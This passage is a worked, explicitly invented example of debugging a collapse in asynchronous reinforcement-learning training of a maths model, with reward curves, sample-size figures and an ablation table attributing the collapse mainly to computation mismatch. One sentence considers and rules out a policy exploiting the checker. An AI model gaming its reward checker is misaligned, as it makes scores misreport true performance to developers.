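A second invented run trains a model on maths asynchronously, using responses up to four updates old. The reward rises from 0.35 to 0.62 by step 300 and falls to 0.20 by step 340. About half of the groups are mixed until the collapse, so successes aren't too rare. The average token weight stays at 1.00, but the effective sample size for whole responses falls from 85% at step 200 to 30% at step 280. Entropy starts to rise at step 285, and the gradient spikes at step 297.

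The developer re-marks a sample of answers by hand. True accuracy fell along with the reward, which argues against a policy exploiting the checker. The tests then give these results:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Solvable problems only | Collapses at step 280 |
| Solvable problems, batch four times as large | Collapses at step 300 |
| Solvable problems, synchronous sampling | Collapses at step 450 |
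| Solvable problems, synchronous sampling, matched computation | Stable for 1,500 steps |
| Solvable problems, asynchronous sampling, matched computation | Stable for 1,500 steps |

After the third row, the developer might have blamed staleness and stopped at step 400, just before the collapse. The last row shows that the run can use old responses without collapsing once the computation matches. Mismatch was therefore the main cause, and staleness only made the collapse happen sooner. The developer can keep asynchronous sampling, but still has to confirm the fix on the original problems, where longer responses could make the remaining staleness more harmful.
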